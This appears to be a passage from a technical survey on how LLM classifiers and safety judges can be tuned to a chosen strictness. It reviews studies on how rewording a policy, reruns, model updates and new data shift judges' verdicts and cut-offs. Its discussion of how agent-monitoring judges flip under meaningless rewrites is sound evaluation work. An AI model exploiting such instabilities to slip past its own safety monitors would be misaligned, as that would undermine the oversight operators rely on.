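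Several differences could explain the contrast with the diabetes experiment. The models are newer and mostly larger, many of them could reason before answering, and the prompt described the decision problem in full, whereas Liu and colleagues used one sentence. The explicit prompt was not enough by itself, because the weaker models without reasoning barely responded to it. The triage study used one template for costs and one for thresholds, so it does not show whether these models would also pass the mirror test with paraphrased costs.

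In the earlier study of diagnoses, Yamin and colleagues found that even a strong model, GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning, had trouble adopting a prescribed cost function. The prompts included a third cost, for deferring the decision, which may have made the task harder.

A model can follow the cost ratio faithfully and still end up at the wrong operating point. The triage study compares each decision with the model's own probability, and most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Suppose a hospital considers a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary admission, so that p* is 1/6. If one in six of the patients to whom the model gives a 5% chance of being an emergency is one, the right cut-off on the model's scale is 0.05, which corresponds to a ratio of 19:1. A model that follows a 5:1 instruction will use 1/6 as its cut-off instead and send too many emergencies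 home.

Yamin and colleagues suggest estimating the corrected ratio from a modest sample of cases that the hospital's own clinicians have reviewed. The hospital can then write 19:1 in the prompt, or ask the model only for a probability and have code apply the cut-off of 0.05. Both options use the same reviewed cases. The first depends on how well the model follows the stated ratio, and the Claude models were least faithful at such lopsided ratios. In the second, the code applies the cut-off exactly, but the probabilities that the model states are coarse.

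## Stability when wording, format and context change

An operator wants the operating point to move when they make an instruction stricter, but not when they fix a typo or reformat a list. If a stricter instruction lowers the FPR by five points, that is useful control when rewording moves it by half a point, but no control when rewording moves it by ten. The earlier experiments were not encouraging. Both models that responded correctly to stated error costs failed when the researchers paraphrased the sentence, and naming the reply "I abstain" changed abstention far more than changing the threshold did.

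A simple way to compare the two effects is to divide one by the other:

R = (share of verdicts that flip when the strictness changes) / (share that flip when only the wording changes)

If R is near 1, an operator who sees the flags change after an edit can't tell whether the new strictness or the new wording caused the change.

### Rewriting a safety judge's policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured both parts of this ratio in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Their judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers tested three principles. Verdicts should stay the same when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning. They should change in the expected direction when the policy becomes more lenient. Any remaining instability should fall on cases that people also find ambiguous.

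For the first principle, they rewrote the policy in three ways. One changed the syntax, for example from active to passive voice. Another replaced words with synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved exceptions to the front. For example, a ban on sharing private information without verified authorization became a permission to share it with authorization, followed by the ban. They used a rewrite only if three annotators all found that it left the policy unchanged in six respects, including the force of the rule, its exceptions and the level of risk it tolerates.

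The judges were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, small models of the kind companies use for bulk judging. The researchers later added a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol. Each model judged between 200 and 500 records at temperature 0, and judged each record three times with the same prompt to measure how often verdicts change when the input stays the same.

Beyond this background noise, the rewrites flipped between 1.1% and 7.6% of the small judges' verdicts on average. Moving the exceptions flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, and changing the syntax flipped 10.4% of Gemini's. In one record, an agent republished public-health material on a blog, which human annotators labelled safe. DeepSeek also called it safe in all three identical runs and after the syntax change, but it answered "unsafe" and cited copyright after the synonym change and again after the exceptions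 moved.

Adding version numbers and review notes to the policy, without changing its rules, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". Official-looking text may therefore make models apply a policy slightly more strictly. However, GPT-5.4-mini, which had the 10.5% rate, also changed 6.8% of its verdicts between identical runs, so some of its flips may be random variation.

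### From a strict policy to a lenient one

The test of the second principle used two policies that covered the same risks. The strict one used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions" and instructed the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one used "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly" and instructed the judge to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one flipped between 32% and 70.5% of the small judges' verdicts, and at least 99% of those flips went from "unsafe" to "safe".

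For Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the switch flipped 32.0% of verdicts. The rewrites flipped 4.3%, made up of 0.7% background noise and 3.6% beyond it, so R is 32.0 / 4.3 = 7.4. The denominator includes the background noise because the operator has to tolerate it too. The next table gives the same figures for every judge and adds the effect of a much milder change, which softened "must not" to "should avoid" and left the rest of the policy alone.

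| Judge | Identical reruns | Rewrites, average | Worst rewrite | Mild softening | Strict to lenient | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 9.5% | 7.8% | 61.5% | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 5.6% | 32.0% | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% | 2.5% | 70.5% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 11.5% | 7.2% | 35.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% | 7.5% | 59.0% | 10.7 |

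Changing the policy completely had four to eleven times the effect of rewording it, which doesn't support the paper's claim that judges respond to real and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". These ratios are approximate, because the policy switch was tested on 200 records from one benchmark and the rewrites on a partly different set.

The claim does hold for small changes. With all four small judges, softening "must not" to "should avoid" flipped fewer verdicts than the worst meaningless rewrite, so R is below 1 by that comparison. Some of the softened policies may hardly have differed from the original, since annotators found no change of meaning in about 30% of the rewrites that the researchers had designed to alter it slightly. Operators can therefore rely on instructions to separate a very strict policy from a very lenient one, but not to make small adjustments between them.

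GPT-5.6-sol did best, with no more flips under rewrites than under identical reruns. That comparison probably favors the model slightly. The researchers seem to have compared each rewrite with the majority verdict of the three reruns, but measured noise by comparing single reruns with each other. Single runs differ from each other more often than they differ from a majority, so the comparison could miss a small effect of wording.

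The results also depend on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini had been the small judge least affected by rewrites, but when Weng and colleagues started from a second policy with a different structure, it became the most affected, at 6.1% beyond noise, and Claude Haiku fell to 0.5%. An operator has to run this test on the policy the judge will use.

### Clear cases flip too

Rewording would matter less if it changed verdicts only where people disagree. One of the two benchmarks makes this testable because each record has two human labels, one given under strict instructions and one under lenient ones. The researchers called a record clear if the labels agreed and ambiguous if they didn't.

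The rewrites had almost the same effect on clear and ambiguous records. Beyond noise, they flipped 2.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on clear records and 3.8% on ambiguous ones. The figures were 3.3% and 4.0% for Claude Haiku, and 3.7% and 3.3% for DeepSeek. Sending ambiguous cases to human reviewers would therefore leave most of the flipped verdicts uncorrected.

The clear records also suggest that too many verdicts flipped, even though nearly all the strict-to-lenient flips went in the expected direction. People gave these records the same label under strict and lenient instructions, so a judge that matched them would have kept its verdicts. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy flipped 30% to 68% of them. The policies in the experiment may differ more than the annotators' instructions did, which would justify some of these flips. But a test that counts only the direction of flips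 cannot detect a judge that changes far too many verdicts.

Weng and colleagues combine their three principles into a score between 0 and 1. GPT-5.4-mini gets 0.70 and GPT-5.6-sol gets 0.54, even though rewrites affected the larger model less. The separate components are more informative than this total. The larger model scores zero on one component, which is based on the share of its flips that occurred on clear records under meaning-preserving rewrites. That share was 31%, but a judge with very few flips can have a high share, and some of those flips would have happened on an identical rerun.

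### Cases near the cut-off flip first

An LLM judge can respond correctly to a strictness instruction and still give unstable verdicts, because both its response to the instruction and its stability depend on how far each case's log-odds are from the cut-off. A verdict flips only when a change in the prompt moves the log-odds by at least that distance. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a general form of this condition for image classifiers, with no assumptions about the classifier.

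Suppose each unit of log-odds near the cut-off contains 10% of the cases. A lenient policy that lowers every case's log-odds of "unsafe" by 4 units flips 40% of the cases, all from "unsafe" to "safe". A rewrite that moves each case half a unit up or down at random flips 5%. If the operator makes both changes at once, every case still moves down, by 3.5 or 4.5 units, so all the flips are still from "unsafe" to "safe". A large change in strictness can therefore produce flips that all go in the intended direction, even if the judge's log-odds shift with every rewording.

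Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, measured such shifts directly. They asked four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage of text in the prompt. The log-odds of "yes" after the text was added followed a nearly straight line:

new log-odds ≈ a × old log-odds + b

LLaVA-1.5-7B had a = 0.55 and b = −1.05 on a test of whether objects are present in a picture. The new log-odds are zero when the old log-odds are 1.05 / 0.55 = 1.9, a probability of 87%. Adding an irrelevant passage therefore had the same effect as raising the cut-off for "yes" from 50% to 87%.

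Yet only 2.3% of the answers changed, because the model was rarely that undecided about whether an object was there. On a broader test, the equivalent cut-off was almost the same, at 88%, but 9.0% of the answers changed. The number of changed answers depends both on how far the cut-off moves and on how many cases lie in the range it crosses. A prompt that seems stable on easy test cases may therefore be much less stable on difficult ones.

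The same pattern appears in a judge that compares two answers. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts. Where it had called a tie, an identical rerun changed the outcome 43% of the time, compared with about 5% where it had strongly preferred one answer. (Part of this is built in, because a tie has a boundary on either side.)

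A low flip rate can also hide a large change in the error rate an operator cares about. If a rewording lowers the criterion by 0.2 for the classifier with d′ = 2 and an FPR of 1%, the verdict changes for fewer than 1% of the harmless messages. But the FPR rises to 1.7%, so the stream with 9,900 harmless messages produces 166 false alarms instead of 99.

### Whether newer and larger models are steadier

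*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of how prompt format affects accuracy. In a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, changes in capitalization, spacing or separators had a considerable effect, and several other studies found the same for the order of answer options. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing lettered options with numbered ones reversed the ranking of four open models on a science test. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites an earlier finding that answers a model gives with more confidence are also more stable when the prompt changes, as one would expect if cases near the cut-off flip first.

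Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger ones were less sensitive to the prompt. Fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. But even when two equivalent prompts produced the same answer, the way the models combined the words of the question often changed substantially, so a stable answer doesn't guarantee a stable underlying score.

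Romanou and colleagues included two models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests without changing the meaning and recorded how much accuracy each model lost under the worst alteration of each type:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other changes to words | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
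| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 6.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 points | 0.0 points |

The larger models were far more robust to stray quotation marks and line breaks, but hardly more robust to damaged words. Written reasoning didn't help much either, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss under changes to words from 2.8 points to 2.4. The models did well on paraphrased questions, but the researchers had another language model write the paraphrases and suspect that this may have made the questions easier.

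These figures measure accuracy, which can stay the same while the operating point moves. The researchers also reworded the questions rather than an instruction on strictness, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of rewording such an instruction.

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on the same questions with 12 prompt templates. When they took the option with the highest token probability as the answer, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on the science test ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answer and another model checked it, the standard deviation was half a point. Gemma's written answers were mostly correct under every template, but the token probabilities at the expected position didn't always reflect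 them.

This is a good reason to distrust some of the more dramatic early results, but it doesn't show that individual answers are stable. When human annotators checked answers on six tests, only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. On the hardest multiple-choice test, only 52% were. Average accuracy barely moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

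### Reruns and model updates

Verdicts can also change even when the prompt stays the same. Yorke ran GPT-4.1 three times on the same day, at temperature 0 and with a fixed model version. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved toward one of the two models being compared and 49 toward the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out. An operator who watches only the overall flag rate would therefore see almost no change, even though a user who submits the same text twice might get different decisions.

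Even at temperature 0, tiny numerical differences remain between runs. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports that changing the graphics processor or configuration could alter the chosen answer when two options were nearly tied. Reasoning may amplify such differences. Yorke's judge changed 18% to 21% of its outcomes between identical runs when it reasoned first, and 2% to 7% when it returned only a label.

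This noise limits what an operator can learn from a single comparison. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy ahead of helpfulness, 26.9% of the outcomes changed. Identical reruns of the two prompts changed 20% on average, so the new criteria changed only 1.3 times as many outcomes as rerunning the same prompt. Asking for the label alone changed 41.6%, mostly by turning wins and losses into ties, although that prompt also left out some other instructions.

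Providers can also update a model without changing its name. Weng and colleagues later repeated their experiment through the same services. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy now flipped 62% of DeepSeek's verdicts, down from 70.5%, and 24% of Claude Haiku's, down from 32%. The effect beyond noise of a syntax change on Gemini fell from 10.4% to 2.1%. Weng and colleagues can't confirm that the models had changed, but they now recommend recording the model version and date with every such test.

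Some models don't drift even when they are called by a general name instead of a fixed version. Yorke also compared runs from May and August 2026 that used a general name, and about 19% of the outcomes differed, which is no more than the difference between runs on a single day.

### An external threshold needs a frozen prompt

Rewording the prompt also affects a filter with an external threshold, because it changes the scores to which the threshold applies. Those scores are token probabilities, which Hua and colleagues consider a poor way to grade answers. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that the prompt template typically influenced the logits more than the question did, though they tested only old or small models of up to 4 billion parameters. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) compared 12 open models under four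 prompt styles and found that the calibration of the models' confidence depended on the style.

If LLaVA's log-odds follow the straight line that Wang and colleagues found, changing to 0.55 times their old value minus 1.05, a cut-off of 50% no longer selects the same cases. But the ranking stays about the same, and lowering the cut-off to 26% restores nearly all of the old decisions. Rescoring labelled examples is enough to find this new cut-off, whereas someone who relies on an instruction has to search for a new wording.

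An operator can move an external threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing the prompt. When the prompt itself sets the operating point, every adjustment changes its wording, for example from "be careful" to "be very careful", and the new wording may also shift the classifier's decisions in ways the operator didn't intend.

Even when the prompt is fixed, the messages vary in style and contain typos. The evidence on this is fairly reassuring. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on French texts with accents and apostrophes removed or typing errors added. With up to a tenth of the words altered, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 points, and a calibration temperature fitted on clean text still worked on the altered text.

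Earlier turns of a conversation are harder to deal with because an operator can't control what users discuss before they send the message that the filter has to judge. Wang and colleagues saw similar shifts in log-odds when they put an unrelated dialogue before the question. A cut-off fitted on isolated messages may therefore be wrong for the same messages in the middle of a long chat. The operator can either fit the cut-off on messages with realistic conversations attached or show the filter each message by itself. The second option keeps the scores steadier, but the filter can miss requests that are harmful only in context.

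## Whether a setting carries over to other models and data

An operator who has found a setting that works will eventually replace the model, use the filter on a new kind of message, or change the prompt. After such a change, the same instruction or numerical cut-off may not reproduce the old operating point. An instruction can have a different effect on another model, or on the same model doing another task. A cut-off can fail in both of these situations, and also when someone edits the prompt that produces the scores.

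The direction of an instruction's effect usually carries over better than its size. When Weng and colleagues switched four judges from a strict policy to a lenient one, nearly all the verdicts that flipped did so in the intended direction, but the share that flipped ranged from 32% to 70.5%.

### One prompt, ten judges

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 designs for a judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect, combining ten current models with three prompts of increasing length and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design had the reference answers and judged the same 600 answers, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro in response to very hard exam questions. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%.

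The designs differed much more in the kind of error they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. It fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Multiplying these shares by the number of errors gives the counts behind them, out of 1,200 verdicts per model and prompt:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, short prompt | Long prompt | Correct answers rejected, short prompt | Long prompt |
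|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34 | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| All ten models | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |

The longer prompt made the judges stricter overall, mostly by making them reject more correct answers. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro account for 97 of the 150 additional rejections, and neither accepted fewer wrong answers. On GPT-5.5, the longer prompt removed 13 wrong acceptances and added 11 wrong rejections, which may be a good tradeoff. An operator who tuned the prompt on that model and then moved to GPT-5.6 Terra would have had 47 more wrong rejections and no fewer wrong acceptances.

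Some of these rejections may have come from following the instructions. Under the long prompt, the judge must check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and reject an answer that contains a single critical error even if its result looks plausible. The labels don't reflect this rule, because they came mostly from a vote among the 60 designs, most of which had not received it. If the rule did cause some of the rejections, the models differed in how literally they took it, and from the operator's point of view the setting still failed to carry over.

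The choice of model also mattered most for individual verdicts. Over all 600 answers, two designs that differed only in the model gave different verdicts 4.1% of the time, compared with 2.5% for designs that differed only in the prompt and 2.0% for those that differed only in reasoning effort. The order was the same on the 47 answers where fewer than 90% of the designs agreed, though the rates were higher, as expected for answers selected for disagreement, at 36.5%, 17.5% and 13.5%.

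### Asking small judges to be strict or lenient

The long prompt changed many things at once. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested a simpler change, giving small open models used as judges a "strict" or "lenient" persona in the system prompt. The lenient persona includes instructions to award partial credit and forgive errors. The judges marked answers to questions on mathematics, science and common sense, with about 65,000 verdicts per setting. The table shows how each persona changed accuracy, in percentage points.

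| Judge | Strict, quick verdict | Lenient, quick verdict | Strict, after reasoning | Lenient, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1 | −10.2 | −5.4 | −2.4 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | −1.4 | −1.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The word "lenient" had a drastic effect on Llama when it answered at once and a small one when it reasoned first. "Strict" hurt Phi-4-mini's performance mainly when it reasoned first. Qwen3-4B's immediate verdicts improved under all six personas that Laddha and colleagues tried, including "strict" and "lenient", so the improvement probably had little to do with strictness.

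Laddha and colleagues treat the steadiness of the larger judges as resistance to manipulation. This is useful if an attacker wrote the persona, but if the operator wrote it to change the operating point, it may mean that the instruction doesn't work.

Accuracy alone can't show whether Qwen3-14B responded to the personas, and the paper doesn't report the two error rates separately. Suppose a judge has 89.5% accuracy on a set where half the answers are correct, and its cut-off is already at the most accurate position. Shifting its criterion c by 0.1 would change each error rate by about two percentage points, in opposite directions, but lower accuracy by only 0.1 points. Qwen3-14B may therefore have responded a little. A large response is unlikely, because a shift of 0.2 would have lowered such a judge's accuracy by about half a point.

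### The same words on another task

A prompt's effect can also change when the model stays the same. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models check whether a piece of work met a single written requirement. The work consisted of research reports of about 7,000 tokens and coding-agent records averaging 49,000 tokens. Human annotators had decided whether each requirement was met.

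The researchers added either a strict or a flexible instruction to the end of the usual prompt. Under the strict instruction, the judge was to say "yes" only if the work met the requirement explicitly and completely, and "no" if anything was implicit, ambiguous or partial. Under the flexible instruction, it was to accept equivalent wording. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of met requirements that the judge classified correctly and the share of unmet requirements that it classified correctly.

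| Judge | Strict, research | Strict, coding | Flexible, research | Flexible, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −4.0 | −9.2 | +1.8 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −2.9 | −4.6 | +2.4 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.0 | +2.8 | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.6 | +8.5 | −2.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.4 | +11.8 | −0.7 | −5.2 |

On coding records, the strict ending helped Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points, also helped GPT-OSS-120B, and hurt Kimi by 9.2 points. On research reports, it made almost no difference to Qwen and slightly hurt GPT-OSS-120B.

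Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The judges' default cut-offs could also explain the pattern, since a strict instruction improves a judge that accepts too much and harms one that already rejects too much. Without separate error rates for each prompt, neither explanation can be ruled out. The figures are also rough because they come from a fifth of the benchmark, about 170 coding requirements. If the sample resembles the whole, only about 30 of these were unmet, so a few changed verdicts could move the score by several points.

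The errors the researchers inspected under the usual prompts support the idea that defaults depend on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding records, often treating optional conditions as compulsory, but permissive with research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning and near matches. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive with coding records and strict about facts and formatting in research reports. Telling GPT-5.4 to "be stricter" would therefore correct its bias on research reports but worsen it on coding records.

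### What "possible" means to different models

Settings are hard to carry over partly because words of degree don't name fixed quantities. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to eleven expressions such as "unlikely" and "almost certain". They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

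On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For words between these three, they tended to give higher numbers than people. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also differed most from each other on this word. People disagree about it too, with some placing it near zero and others near fifty.

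These differences are large enough to matter for a filter. Suppose an operator writes "flag the message if it is possible that it is unsafe" and takes "possible" to mean a 37% chance. By the cost formula, a 37% cut-off weights a miss 1.7 times as heavily as a false alarm. If the model applies "possible" as 51% instead, it weights the two errors about equally.

Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. It also led a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to reverse the scale in one trial and give "impossible" a 90% chance.

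Petridis and colleagues also asked each model to turn a number into a word and then, in a new conversation, to turn that word back into a number. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than the average error of about 25 it would get by always answering 50. An operator can't expect "likely" and "very likely" to work as two settings with such a model.

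Assigning a number to an isolated word is easier than applying the word to a message. Belem and colleagues, whose earlier work Petridis and colleagues discuss, found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when it accompanies a statement they would label true. The meaning of "likely" may therefore vary from message to message within one filter. Writing "70%" removes this ambiguity, but the experiments on numerical thresholds showed that the model may not apply the number.

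### A cut-off under a new prompt

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the effect of changing the prompt while keeping the same probability cut-off. Qwen3-4B answered multiple-choice science questions only when the probability it gave its chosen option met the cut-off, which they had set so that at most 10% of the answers should be wrong.

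With the original prompt, the model answered 86.9% of the questions and got 7.3% of those answers wrong. A more formal wording hardly changed the results, with 90.0% answered and 7.8% of those wrong. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning lowered the share answered to 67.4% and raised the error rate to 20.3%, twice the permitted level. Setting a new cut-off on examples scored under the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36.0% of the questions.

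Recalibration restored the error rate but not the usefulness of the scores. Salem and colleagues say the problem arose because the reasoning prompt spread probability more evenly over the options. This would explain why the model answered fewer questions at the old cut-off, but not why so many of those answers were wrong. At a given score, the model must also have been right less often than before. Changing the cut-off cannot fix that, so an operator in this position would do better to return to the old prompt.

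### A cut-off on new data

A cut-off can fail when the mix of easy and hard questions changes, even if the prompt and subject stay the same. Salem and colleagues set one on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% error limit in 47% of repeated random splits of the data, compared with 11% when the mix was not deliberately changed. When they defined difficulty by another model's scores instead of Qwen's own, the figure was 31%. Using separate cut-offs for easy, medium and hard questions reduced these failure rates to between 0% and 2%.

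For a safety filter, the equivalent change is in the harmless traffic. For example, a new feature might bring in many medical questions, which resemble unsafe requests more than small talk does. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls a cut-off's ability to keep its intended FPR through such changes "calibration transfer", and warns that harmless examples from curated collections can differ greatly from what real users write.

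The worst failures appear in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), which moved cut-offs between two datasets for probes that read the internal activity of image-and-text models. The moved cut-offs missed the 5% target FPR in 9 of 16 configurations for one model and 11 of 16 for the other, with FPRs as high as 79% and 67%. Resetting each cut-off to a percentile of the harmless examples' scores in the new dataset met the target every time, but this was largely guaranteed because the same examples were used to reset and check each cut-off.

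*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* reports a similar failure for a guardrail based on text similarity. The researchers chose a cut-off that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. When the requests used new templates and formats, the same cut-off flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

Other cut-offs carried over well to new data. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT for a 1% FPR on one collection of legitimate email and tested it on another, the FPR was 2.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4 it was 0.6%. In tests of *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries for omissions, cut-offs moved between datasets kept errors within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases, with 15.5% in the other. The original cut-offs had kept errors well below the limit, which left a safety margin. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) also found that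 risk stayed broadly near its target when cut-offs were moved between two collections of factual questions.

Moving a cut-off to a different scoring method is riskier than moving it to different data. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared the two and found substantially worse results when the scoring method changed, because a score of, say, 0.8 can be common under one method and rare under another. The same problem arises when a cut-off is moved to a new model.

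Too strict a cut-off is a failure as well, though a less visible one. Salem and colleagues moved a cut-off for Llama-3.1-8B from a harder test to the science questions, and the model answered only 28.8% of them. Setting the cut-off on labelled science questions alone gave these results:

| Labelled questions from the new test | Share answered |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 27.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% |
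| 250 | 68.2% |
| 500 | 70.4% |

With 25 labels the method can't release any answers, because it takes at least 29 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. Once there were at least 100 new labels, adding the old ones made the results worse. With 500 new labels, the model could answer only 41.7% of the questions when the combined data was used. In the opposite direction, moving from an easier dataset to a harder one can make a cut-off too permissive, as happened when probabilities fitted on TriviaQA were used on PopQA.

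### Resetting a number and rewriting a sentence

Both methods therefore need checking on the new system. They differ in what the operator does when the check fails:

| What changed | Instruction in the prompt | External cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Run the old labelled messages again and try new wordings | Rescore the old labelled messages and reset the cut-off |
| The task or data | Label new messages, then try new wordings | Label new messages, then reset the cut-off |
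| Another part of the prompt | Run the old labelled messages again and try new wordings if the error rates have moved | Rescore the old labelled messages and reset the cut-off |

Both columns require the same labelling, but testing instructions takes more model calls. Scoring 1,000 labelled messages once gives the error rates at every possible cut-off. Testing an instruction on them gives the error rates for only that wording, so trying twenty wordings takes 20,000 calls. The best of the twenty will also look somewhat better than it is, and the operator needs fresh messages to find out by how much. The search may also fail to find a wording that works. Gemma responded to a requested threshold only after researchers had reworded the prompt, and none of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's three prompts made Gemini 3.7 Flash reject more than a handful of correct answers.

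If nobody checks the setting on the new system, however, a copied cut-off may do more harm than a copied instruction, because a raw cut-off is meaningful only on the scale of the old scores, whereas an instruction adjusts the new model's own default. The FPR of 79% is worse than any result of the wording changes in this section, but none of these studies compared the two directly by moving both an instruction and a cut-off between the same two systems. Operators can avoid the worst errors by recording the target FPR and keeping the labelled messages so that they can recompute the cut-off.

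## Training and steering models to follow a requested threshold

Instructions may be unreliable only because developers haven't trained models to follow them. Ordinary training does little to make a model treat "90% certain" differently from "50% certain". Moon's fine-tuning got one small model to follow the order of four thresholds, but asking for a short reply undid the effect. Other researchers have tried training at a larger scale, changing the model's internal activity, and automatically searching for a better prompt.

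### Penalties in the training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. Like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticized, the usual reward makes guessing free. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that 11 models that were near the frontier at the time typically declined fewer than 1% of questions, even when the prompt threatened a penalty of 100 points for an error. (The newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more as the penalty rose.)

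They then added the penalty to the training reward. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and "I don't know" earned 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ) (50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10). They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems for each of five penalties. Wrong answers fell from 11.4% of the problems at λ = 0 to 2.75% at λ = 10, while abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. This training needs problems with known answers but no labels for the model's confidence.

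The penalty set the operating point only approximately. When the researchers scored all five copies under each penalty, the copy trained with that penalty scored highest in only three of the five comparisons. In a similar experiment on logic puzzles, the model learned to decline every puzzle when trained with a penalty of 20.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) helps explain why the result is hard to predict. Before training, its model got 70.1% of its answers right, so answering every problem would be no better than abstaining at a penalty of 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. With a penalty 25% above this break-even point, the trained model still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy had passed the new break-even level of 75% within 40 training steps. With a penalty four times the original break-even point, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only about 80%, and it stopped answering during training.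 The operating point therefore depends on whether the model gets better at the task before it learns to abstain.

A model that has stopped answering may not recover, because every response earns 0, leaving no differences in reward to learn from. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) analyzes this kind of collapse and proposes a fix that resembles training the model to report its confidence.

### One model for every threshold

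Training a separate model for each penalty is impractical for an operator who wants to change the threshold by editing the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore trained one model on all five penalties, picking one at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but the rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained only on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better overall, so the model trained on all five had probably learned something close to a single compromise between them.

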